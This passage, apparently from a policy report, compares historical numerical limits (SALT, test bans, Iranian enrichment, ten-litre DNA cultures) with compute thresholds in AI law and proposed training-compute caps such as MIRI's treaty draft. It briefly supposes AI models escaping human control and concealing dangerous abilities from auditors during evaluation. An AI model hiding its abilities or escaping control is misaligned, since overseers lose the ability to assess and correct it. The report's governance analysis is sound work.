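| Iranian enrichment: 5,060 centrifuges and 300 kg of uranium | Capacity and total | About half the working centrifuges and 3 per cent of the uranium | IAEA | Better centrifuges, which the agreement also restricted | 2016–2019 | The United States withdrew, then Iran broke the limits |
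| Recombinant DNA culture: 10 litres | Unit | Between laboratory and industrial scale | Researchers' own institutions and NIH | None clear | 1976 to early 1980s | NIH turned it into a trigger threshold |
| Schedule 1 chemical agents: 1 tonne per country | Total, plus limits on vessels | Far below military stockpiles, but enough for research | OPCW | Agents not on the list | Since 1997 | Still in force |
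| Risky pathogen experiments: no number | Restriction by type | Halted work already under way | US funding agencies | Private or foreign funding | Since 2014, in changing forms | A broader ban replaced earlier rules in 2026 |

### Three meanings of success

A "successful" limit may be one that everyone obeyed, one that changed behavior, or one that made a disaster less likely. The cases rank differently on each of these measures.

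The reactor limit was obeyed best, since utilities could not build without a permit. Both superpowers largely kept to the launcher freeze and the test limit. *Great strategic debate*, a paper from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, describes disputes over both agreements but concludes that nobody gained a significant advantage by cheating. It reaches the same conclusion about the treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating on a huge scale, and that is a reason for some caution about its other findings. Iran's limits rank near the bottom because Iran eventually broke them openly.

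The order almost reverses when the limits are ranked by how much they changed conduct. Iran gave up far more than anyone else, and the pathogen rules stopped projects that scientists were already running. No known reactor design shrank to fit the American limit. The test limit falls in between. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* credits it with reducing the explosive force of new warheads, since both countries had carried out many tests above 150 kilotons in the 1960s. But better accuracy was already making very large warheads less necessary.

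The evidence on whether the limits reduced danger is the weakest. The Iranian limits probably did the most good while they lasted, because they gave other governments about a year's warning instead of two or three months. SALT I probably did the least, since both arsenals gained thousands of warheads under it. The pathogen rules can't be ranked, because nobody knows whether any of the halted experiments would have started an outbreak, and stopping tuberculosis research may itself have done harm.

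A treaty can also make war less likely without removing many weapons. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, credits New START and several earlier treaties with making the two sides' behaviour more predictable. Governments often want more from a limit than safety. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three purposes, disarmament, stability and national advantage, and argues that successful agreements have usually served more than one. American officials liked the test limit partly because it stopped the Soviets from testing very large bombs.

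### When the number stops tracking the danger

A limit can fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone obeys it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article, calls a rule "misspecified" when it fails in this way because it relies on a proxy. An underinclusive rule misses things its drafters meant to cover, as the launcher freeze did by ignoring warheads. An overinclusive rule restricts things its drafters had no reason to restrict, as the ten-litre limit did when companies needed special approval to grow harmless insulin-producing bacteria.

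A proxy that works at first can also become less useful as technology changes. The United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by the number of operations they could theoretically perform per second. It raised the threshold six times between 1991 and 2000, from 195 million operations to 85 billion, because ordinary commercial machines kept catching up. By the late 1990s buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine could work, but the government kept using this measure until 2006.

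Utilities could also get around a limit on reactor size by building more reactors, but four reactors on one site do not risk the same accident as a single reactor four times the size. Computers are different, because a hundred of them linked together can do the work of one supercomputer. A cap on unit size makes most sense when the danger comes from the size of the individual unit.

A good proxy for danger seems to matter more for reducing the danger than for getting the parties to comply. The best evidence that a good proxy helps a limit hold is the one-tonne limit on chemical agents, which has held since 1997. The size of a stock is a good proxy because a larger stock can poison more people. But the launcher freeze also held, even though the number of launchers was a much worse proxy. The freeze may even have been easier to accept because it left both countries free to add warheads.

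### What inspectors can see

Limits are easier to keep when outsiders can measure compliance, but measuring it may also reveal information that makes the inspected party less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. For example, an inspector who visits a base to check that it contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

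Their model has one country that might secretly arm and another that watches it. Suppose the secret effort has a chance s of succeeding in a given period, and the other country has a chance d of detecting it if it does not succeed. A successful effort becomes obvious at once, so:

chance of discovery = s + d × (1 − s)

If s is 10 per cent, raising d from 10 to 50 per cent raises the chance of discovery from 19 to 55 per cent. Leaving aside a discount for future gains and losses, cheating does not pay if:

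chance of discovery × value of the deal ≥ s × gain from the new weapons − cost of building them

More inspection makes it easier to verify that a country is complying. But if inspectors would learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal, the inspected country will refuse to let them in. The two sides can't reach an agreement when no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one and safe enough for the other.

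Iraq, for example, had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow him. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

The model also helps explain why a cap can be easier to agree on than a ban. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a rival if both sides expect some to exist. Ten extra warheads would be less than 1 per cent of New START's limit, but ten Iranian bombs would have transformed the Middle East. This is one reason Iran had to accept daily inspections, while the superpowers could begin with satellite monitoring.

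This trade-off is harder for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and industry use them. Countries almost never reached agreements on widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. With nuclear technology, the two are also hard to tell apart, but its uses are fairly narrow, so countries can accept intrusive inspections without exposing the rest of their economy.

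SALT I is evidence that measurement matters. Coe and Vaynman attribute its success, after similar talks failed in 1964, to better satellites. The choice of unit matters too. In June 1974 the Defense Department and the AEC (1974) suggested limiting nuclear tests by seismic magnitude, at 5.8, instead of by yield. That would have avoided years of argument about how to convert magnitude into yield. But because the rock at the two test sites differed, the Americans could have tested larger bombs than the Soviets under the same limit.

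A limit can apparently hold without accurate measurement. Both countries largely observed the test limit while arguing about the measurements. The ten-litre limit is a clearer example, since companies mostly complied although no outsiders routinely checked their cultures. In Iran, inspectors could measure compliance very well, but the agreement still collapsed.

### How many have to agree

Lamberth and Scharre argue that limits are easier to reach when few countries need to join. For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could settle the important nuclear questions between themselves. New START became harder to replace once the United States insisted on including China. Pathogen research is even harder to limit, because thousands of laboratories have the skills to do it and some don't depend on American funding.

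The Chemical Weapons Convention's quantity limits have lasted even though almost every country is a member. A good explanation, from Lamberth and Scharre, is that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but governments find them much more useful. A large group of countries can probably keep to a limit if few of them badly want to exceed it.

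### Limits that cost little

The reactor and test limits lasted partly because complying with them meant giving up so little. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff reported that proposed plants had reached 1,250 MWe in 1972, so the commission's limit of about 1,300 MWe was roughly 4 per cent above the largest of them. Utilities could keep their planned plants and had to give up only larger ones they might have wanted later.

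The test limit was well below the size of the tests weapon designers had been running, but the American government made sure that it would not need many more large tests. Before the 1974 summit, Kissinger passed on President Nixon's order, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, for a programme to finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons by January 1976. Ernest Graves, an American general who worked on the issue, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Ernest Graves* that he had pressed for both a higher limit and faster testing of large weapons. He said that the final limit was three times the original proposal, which implies that the proposal was 50 kilotons.

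William Hyland, Kissinger's former deputy, remembered the bargaining differently. In his account, reported in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974 76* (2007), the military wanted 600 kilotons and Kissinger brought the figure down to 200 and then 150. The two accounts may describe different stages of the argument, but Nixon's order, written at the time, was based on a limit of 100 kilotons, which fits better with a number that rose late in the talks. Either way, the military had a large say in setting a limit meant to restrain it.

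In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that such limits have good compliance records because governments choose limits that demand little of them, much as a school orchestra makes few mistakes by choosing easy music. They judge a treaty by its "depth", meaning how far it makes countries depart from what they would otherwise have done. SALT II was shallow by this standard, since it would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

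Deeper agreements need stronger penalties because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't apply directly to bombs or centrifuges.

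The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes thought that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, limited means or changing circumstances, and thought discussion worked better than punishment. The dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests fits their view, because much of it came from uncertain measurements. Iran's breaches support their critics, because Iran announced them in advance and used them to bargain.

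Limits that require little sacrifice can still fail. SALT II left plenty of room for growth, yet its limits lasted only until 1986. Countries can also comply for a time with limits that require a large sacrifice, as Iran did for more than three years.

The burden a limit imposes can also change after governments have agreed to it. The ten-litre limit became burdensome once companies wanted to manufacture insulin, while the reactor limit restricted manufacturers little because orders for new plants collapsed. If electricity demand had kept growing, manufacturers would probably have challenged the reactor limit, so its long life looks accidental.

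A limit set at current levels can still prevent the next increase in scale, as the Atomic Energy Commission intended, but only if people would otherwise have made that increase.

### Reviews and expiry dates

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule regularly and updating it quickly, but notes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. The best precedent for revising rules is the recombinant DNA rules, which NIH loosened as evidence came in.

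The reactor limit also had a review date, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission let the date pass without changing the guide. Officials repeatedly revised the number in the supercomputer controls when they needed a different measure instead. The one-tonne chemical limit has lasted unchanged.

If nobody acts, a limit with a review date stays in force, as it did for reactors, while a limit with an expiry date lapses, as New START's did. An expiry date can also weaken an agreement long before it arrives by giving opponents something to attack, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal.

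### Whether the parties still want a deal

None of these features helps much if a government decides that it would be better off without the limit. The Perry World House article *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before it is useful to work out how to enforce it. Iran's agreement is the clearest example, because the United States ended it by withdrawing even though inspections were good and Iran had a record of complying.

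Countries do not need friendly relations to want a deal. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that arms control has been possible in both tense and calm periods. Countries can also keep to a limit without liking its terms, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) reports that the Soviet Union had just stopped testing for 18 months to promote a complete ban, which the Reagan administration flatly rejected. The Heritage Foundation observed that supporters of arms control thought 150 kilotons was much too high, while sceptics thought the limit would preserve a Soviet lead in large warheads.

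Fear of retaliation probably helped some limits hold. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always followed. If the Soviets had openly tested a 500-kiloton bomb, the Americans could have done the same. Iran, by contrast, had accepted limits on centrifuges in exchange for relief from sanctions, so it could not answer new sanctions in kind. It could respond only by enriching more uranium, which the agreement existed to prevent.

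Accidents can also set off retaliation. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned the restraint they had shown about bombing cities. The test treaty's "whoops" clause was a sensible precaution against that kind of escalation.

### The trouble with comparing six cases

In all six cases somebody imposed a restriction, and leaving out failed negotiations makes caps look easier to achieve than they are. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers discussed limits on aircraft and armies, but Coe and Vaynman explain that Britain resisted the necessary inspections because they would have shown how weak its forces were. The cases also come disproportionately from the United States, which has published unusually detailed records.

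Eight limits, three of them between Washington and Moscow, are too few to show which of the six conditions made the difference, since six conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 64 ways. The Iranian limits, for example, were burdensome, had expiry dates and lost American support, and any of these could explain why they failed. The loss of support is the more likely explanation because it came first.

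It is also hard to know what would have happened without a limit. START I cut warheads by about 40 per cent, but Downs and colleagues point out that any estimate of what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built is about a country that no longer exists. It is similarly uncertain how many more reactors would have been ordered, or how many more outbreaks would have happened, without limits.

Finally, a government has powers over its own industry that it lacks over a rival government. The AEC could refuse a permit and NIH could withhold a grant, but neither superpower could stop the other from digging a silo. A regulator can inspect a domestic company without giving a foreign army useful information, although it may have to protect trade secrets. The reactor and recombinant DNA limits are therefore weak evidence of whether rival governments would obey a similar numerical limit.

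A regulator can drop or ignore its own rule without asking anyone, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it approved reactors above 3,800 megawatts. Treaty limits are different because another country is watching. If the United States had approved a 200-kiloton nuclear test, above the 150-kiloton limit it had agreed with the Soviet Union, the Soviets would have objected and would probably have prepared one of their own.

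## Proposals to cap AI training compute, and the laws that use compute thresholds

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting applications for reactors above 3,800 megawatts. No law in the European Union or the United States sets a comparable limit on AI models. Several laws instead set trigger thresholds for training compute, which developers may cross if they accept extra duties.

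### Thresholds in European and American law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. It then has to test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it. Officials can therefore correct individual mistakes where training compute is a poor proxy for risk.

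MIRI's *Summary* of its own treaty proposal puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues work.)

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Restricting access comes close to a ban, but the Commission would have to act on the risks of a particular model, not on its size alone.

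The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties for the largest models stayed on their original timetable, National Law Review reports. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. An internal note listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

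The main American threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Joe Biden introduced it in an October 2023 executive order that required companies to tell the government about their plans, security and safety tests for any model trained with more than that. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two states have since written 10^26 into law.

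California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its compute threshold covers both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

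New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which depended on a model's danger as well as its size.

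Both state laws could be short-lived. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### Bills that would forbid something

Most of the federal bills on powerful models would not cap their size either. A Senate bill from 2025 would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but only Congress could approve it. That would make the threshold much harder to update than the European one.

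The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members proposed in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies, case by case, to shut down or slow models the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The pending bill closest to a scale cap is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Licensing would then replace the cap, and companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development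 and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The bill uses the same threshold as the EU's AI Act, 10^25 operations. A developer that crosses it in Europe must notify officials and run tests. Under the bill, an American developer would have to stop, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

The pause would have no end date. AI companies would have a strong reason to want the new department running quickly, but a president who disliked the industry, or was slow to hire, could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

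The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence depends on a system's abilities and sets no compute threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that might already describe the best models on sale. Developers could argue for years about what counts as a broad range, whereas they can calculate whether training a model took more than 10^25 operations.

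Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

Sanders had already proposed a capacity cap in March. His U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, the sharing of AI's economic gains, and data centres' effects on electricity bills and the environment. It covers any site used for AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or the dense electrical supply typical of AI computing.

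This is stricter than the SALT I freeze on missile silos, because it would also stop unfinished construction and upgrades. It would still leave a lot of computing power in use. Twenty megawatts can run about 14,000 H100 chips, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, those chips would take about three weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### From a pause letter to a treaty

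In March 2023 more than 1,000 business leaders and researchers signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months but did not explain how to measure power.

Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed that countries agree on a limit for training compute and ban the development of any AI system that exceeds it. They would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the cap.

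Scher and colleagues published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. It would remain in force, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that they knew how to build superintelligence safely. The draft divides training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
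| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

For a training run in the middle range, a developer would declare the run's code, data and expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site, and the agreement's technical body could pause it. The body could also allow some specialised training, such as for medicine or safety research.

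People could keep using models trained before the agreement, whatever their size, but the separate limit on post-training would restrict how far companies could improve them. Without it, a company could take a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and train it further with nearly 10^24 more.

Because the agreement would exempt existing models, developers who expected it to take effect in a year would have good reason to finish their largest training runs first. The United States did much the same with its largest nuclear tests before the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976. Negotiators could weaken this incentive by freezing large runs as soon as talks began, or by exempting only models that existed on some earlier date.

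Scher and colleagues would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to move it to a monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models within the compute limits. Governments would control or ban work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across distant computers, and on methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Inspectors would check that monitored training runs used only approved methods from before the agreement. This part of the draft restricts work by type, as the rules on pathogen research do, and the word "significantly" could cause disputes like those over "reasonably anticipated" in those rules.

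### Who could change the numbers

Under the draft, the technical body would test new models in secure conditions and update the limits as it learned more. In an emergency, its director-general could change them for up to 30 days, after which the change would need the Executive Council's approval. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and either could veto a change.

The vetoes let each country block a limit it considers unfair, but they also make it hard to respond to new evidence. If a new training method made models trained with 10^24 FLOP dangerous, either government could block a lower limit once the emergency period ended, and the old limit would presumably remain in force.

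### Why 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of numbers. The aim is to let people have the most capable AI that does not substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows what compute limit would achieve this.

Developers have formulas that use training compute to estimate how accurately a model will predict the next piece of text, but using that accuracy to forecast what the model can do is much harder. The formulas also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

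MIRI also thought in 2025 that the best models might be close to having some dangerous abilities. Companies had said they could no longer rule out their models giving substantial help to a novice trying to make biological or chemical weapons. The spread of AI systems that could do AI research would be a particular problem for the agreement, because it would make the research restrictions much harder to verify.

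Another reason for a low limit is that an agreement takes time to negotiate. MIRI imagined this one taking effect one to two years after publication, so between late 2026 and late 2027. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If so:

10^24 FLOP after one year ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods

10^24 FLOP after two years ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP with 2025 methods

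MIRI believes the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, developers could match the abilities of some strong 2025 models within the cap by the time the agreement began.

MIRI wanted the lower threshold, 10^22, to be high enough that hobbyists and people doing ordinary computing would not cross it by accident.

People with other goals might choose different caps. Someone mainly worried about unemployment might want a cap so low that nobody could train a model better than those already in use, since even small improvements could eliminate jobs. MIRI's main goal is to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes that the truly dangerous level is well above current models. It recommends a cap below current models anyway because it does not know how far above them that level is.

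MIRI calls its figures a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. MIRI also has to hope that 10^22 FLOP would be too little even with methods developed in secret afterwards. It expects negotiators to examine the numbers much more thoroughly and says it is not committed to them.

This is a reasonable case for caution, but it would support a limit of 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 just as well as 10^24. Like the ten-litre limit on bacterial cultures, 10^24 is a rough boundary chosen without good evidence about where the danger begins.

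### How far below current models the cap would be

A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the agreement would allow, would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI. It estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. Both models were near the frontier in 2025, and both would have exceeded the limit.

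The largest models are much further above the cap. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 500 times the cap. Estimates for the newest models are less certain because American companies rarely publish the compute they use, but the leading developers have had no reason to return to million-dollar training runs.

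The agreement would therefore forbid developers from repeating training runs they have already completed. A company could still sell access to its best existing model, but it could not legally train another of the same size, even if it lost that model or found a serious flaw in it.

The limit on post-training would also affect current practice. DeepSeek built R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A crude subtraction of rounded estimates suggests that the extra training took several times the 10^23 FLOP that the agreement would allow.

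Most users would lose little at first, since existing models would remain available. The larger loss would come later, from improvements that were never made. The cap would also restrict universities and small companies that can afford a million-dollar training run, many of whose models would be harmless.

### What sixteen chips can do

At full speed, 16 H100s would need nearly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but developers often achieve only around 40 per cent of a chip's rated speed when they train a large model. At that rate, with each chip rated at about 10^15 operations per second:

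16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about 5 years

Larger clusters are much faster:

| H100 chips at 40 per cent | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

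MIRI gives 730 days, rather than five years, for 16 chips to reach 10^24 operations because it assumes a higher speed. H100s can work about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, and 16 of them running at half that higher speed would take almost exactly 730 days. The agreement counts operations without adjusting for their precision, so a developer that switched to 8-bit numbers would reach the cap sooner. It would usually get a similar model from the same number of operations.

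The calculation assumes that each cluster works alone. If someone linked a hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips without losing any speed, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days. In practice, slow connections between sites would waste much of that computing power, but researchers are working to reduce the loss, which is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research on distributed training.

A higher cap would be easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips are much harder to hide than 1,000. MIRI gave little weight to ease of monitoring when it chose the numbers, and concedes that a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

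### Higher caps, exceptions and oversight

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP. That is a thousand times MIRI's figure and about twice Grok 4's estimated training compute. The cap would have allowed models of the size developers were already training in 2025, but not the larger ones they planned.

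Aguirre would also limit the speed at which anyone could run a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed. This limit covers inference compute, which a cap on training leaves out. Without it, a company that could not train a larger model might get better results by running its existing model on more chips.

A cap at 10^27 FLOP is easier to accept than one at 10^24 because it forbids less, but it would give less protection if MIRI is right about how close the danger is. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would, after two years, be equivalent to a run of 9 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. Aguirre and MIRI both want to prevent superintelligence, and they differ mainly over how much risk to accept while nobody knows how much compute would produce it.

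Some proposals would forbid large training runs everywhere except in one place. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international institution that alone could develop advanced AI, while its member countries enforced a ban on development by anyone else. The smallpox rules similarly confine the virus to two laboratories. But smallpox virus has little commercial value, whereas the consortium would have to take over work that companies have already invested enormous sums in.

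*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a milder treaty, with a compute threshold above which development would need rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. A network of government AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

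Under this treaty, a large but harmless training run could go ahead, which avoids the main drawback of a cap. The treaty would protect people only if auditors could recognise danger in time. MIRI's objection to limits based on capability also applies here, because by the time a dangerous model is ready to test, it may be too late to contain it. Auditors could examine a model at several points during training, which would help if dangerous abilities appeared gradually, but not if they emerged late or the model concealed them.

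### Regulating companies by their spending

Compute thresholds apply to models, but lawmakers could instead set thresholds for companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests applying safety rules to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year, for example $1 billion.

They argue that a single model's training compute leaves out much of what makes a developer risky. A company might keep its most capable system for internal use, secure it poorly or combine several smaller models, and rules that apply to the whole company could cover all of this. Regulators would also not have to decide whether each modified version of a model counted as a new one, and a start-up would not face heavy duties for one unusually large training run.

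Spending has its own weaknesses as a proxy. A large company might spend a billion dollars on harmless products such as better search tools, and a smaller one might find a cheap way to train a dangerous model. Companies could also move spending to affiliates or record it under another heading, although tax authorities and financial regulators have long dealt with such tricks.

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches. California's SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This spares small companies, but one that trained a very large model would also escape some of the strictest rules.

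Spending works much better as a trigger for regulation than as a cap. A legal limit on research budgets would also stop safety work and medical research, which few governments would want to ration. It would do little to enforce a compute limit as low as MIRI's, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, and a company could carry out several hundred of them in a year without spending $1 billion.

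## Whether training compute tracks what makes an AI model dangerous

A cap on training compute can reduce danger only if the models that take the most computation to train are generally the most dangerous. Researchers can't measure danger directly, so most of the evidence is about ability, measured by how well models do on tests. Ability is an imperfect guide to danger, since the same knowledge of chemistry helps a drug company and a poisoner. But a model that can't plan a complicated attack is of little use to an attacker, and an AI system would have to be very capable to escape human control.

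### What more compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model gets steadily better at predicting text as its training compute rises. Larger models trained on more data also do better on various other tasks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Developers would probably not have kept paying for that growth if it had brought them no benefit.

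Models now on sale fit this pattern. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker has to work out a rule from a few examples. *Results*, a table from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives scores for the four models that Anthropic released between late September and mid-November 2026: 61.3 per cent for Haiku 5.5, 83.9 for Sonnet 5.5, 93.3 for Opus 5.5 and 93.8 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic does not publish the models' training compute, but their size and price rise in the same order.

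Developers can also calculate training compute before they start, which they cannot do for ability.

Compute is a worse guide when the models come from different years. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but scores much higher on a broad multiple-choice exam. More compute does not always produce the better model, even within one company. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it put more work into post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A legal cap may stay in force for years, so the comparison across years matters most.

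### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, and both reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of 231 models, found that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

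At that rate, a training run of fixed size is worth 3^t times as much after t years:

3^2.1 ≈ 10

A cap that never changed would therefore permit the equivalent of ten times more compute after about two years.

Newer estimates range widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at threefold a year, by tracking the falling price of using open models and subtracting the part due to cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only 1.6-fold, but it held data and model size fixed, which leaves out much of what developers improve.

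*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis that MIRI published in December 2025, gives an estimate at the other extreme. It tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests. That requirement fell 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The method is fragile, since the yearly fall was about 2-fold at one score and 30,000-fold at another. A critic suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average dropped to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought that newer models were better prepared for the tests. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold within a year, which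 the author also thought quite likely.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho reviewed the evidence, called it "pretty shoddy", and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold.

The higher figures include gains from post-training and from copying larger models, which the 2024 study mostly left out. A cap would have to account for those gains too, so a design based on the threefold figure is probably too optimistic.

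### A cap that has to keep falling

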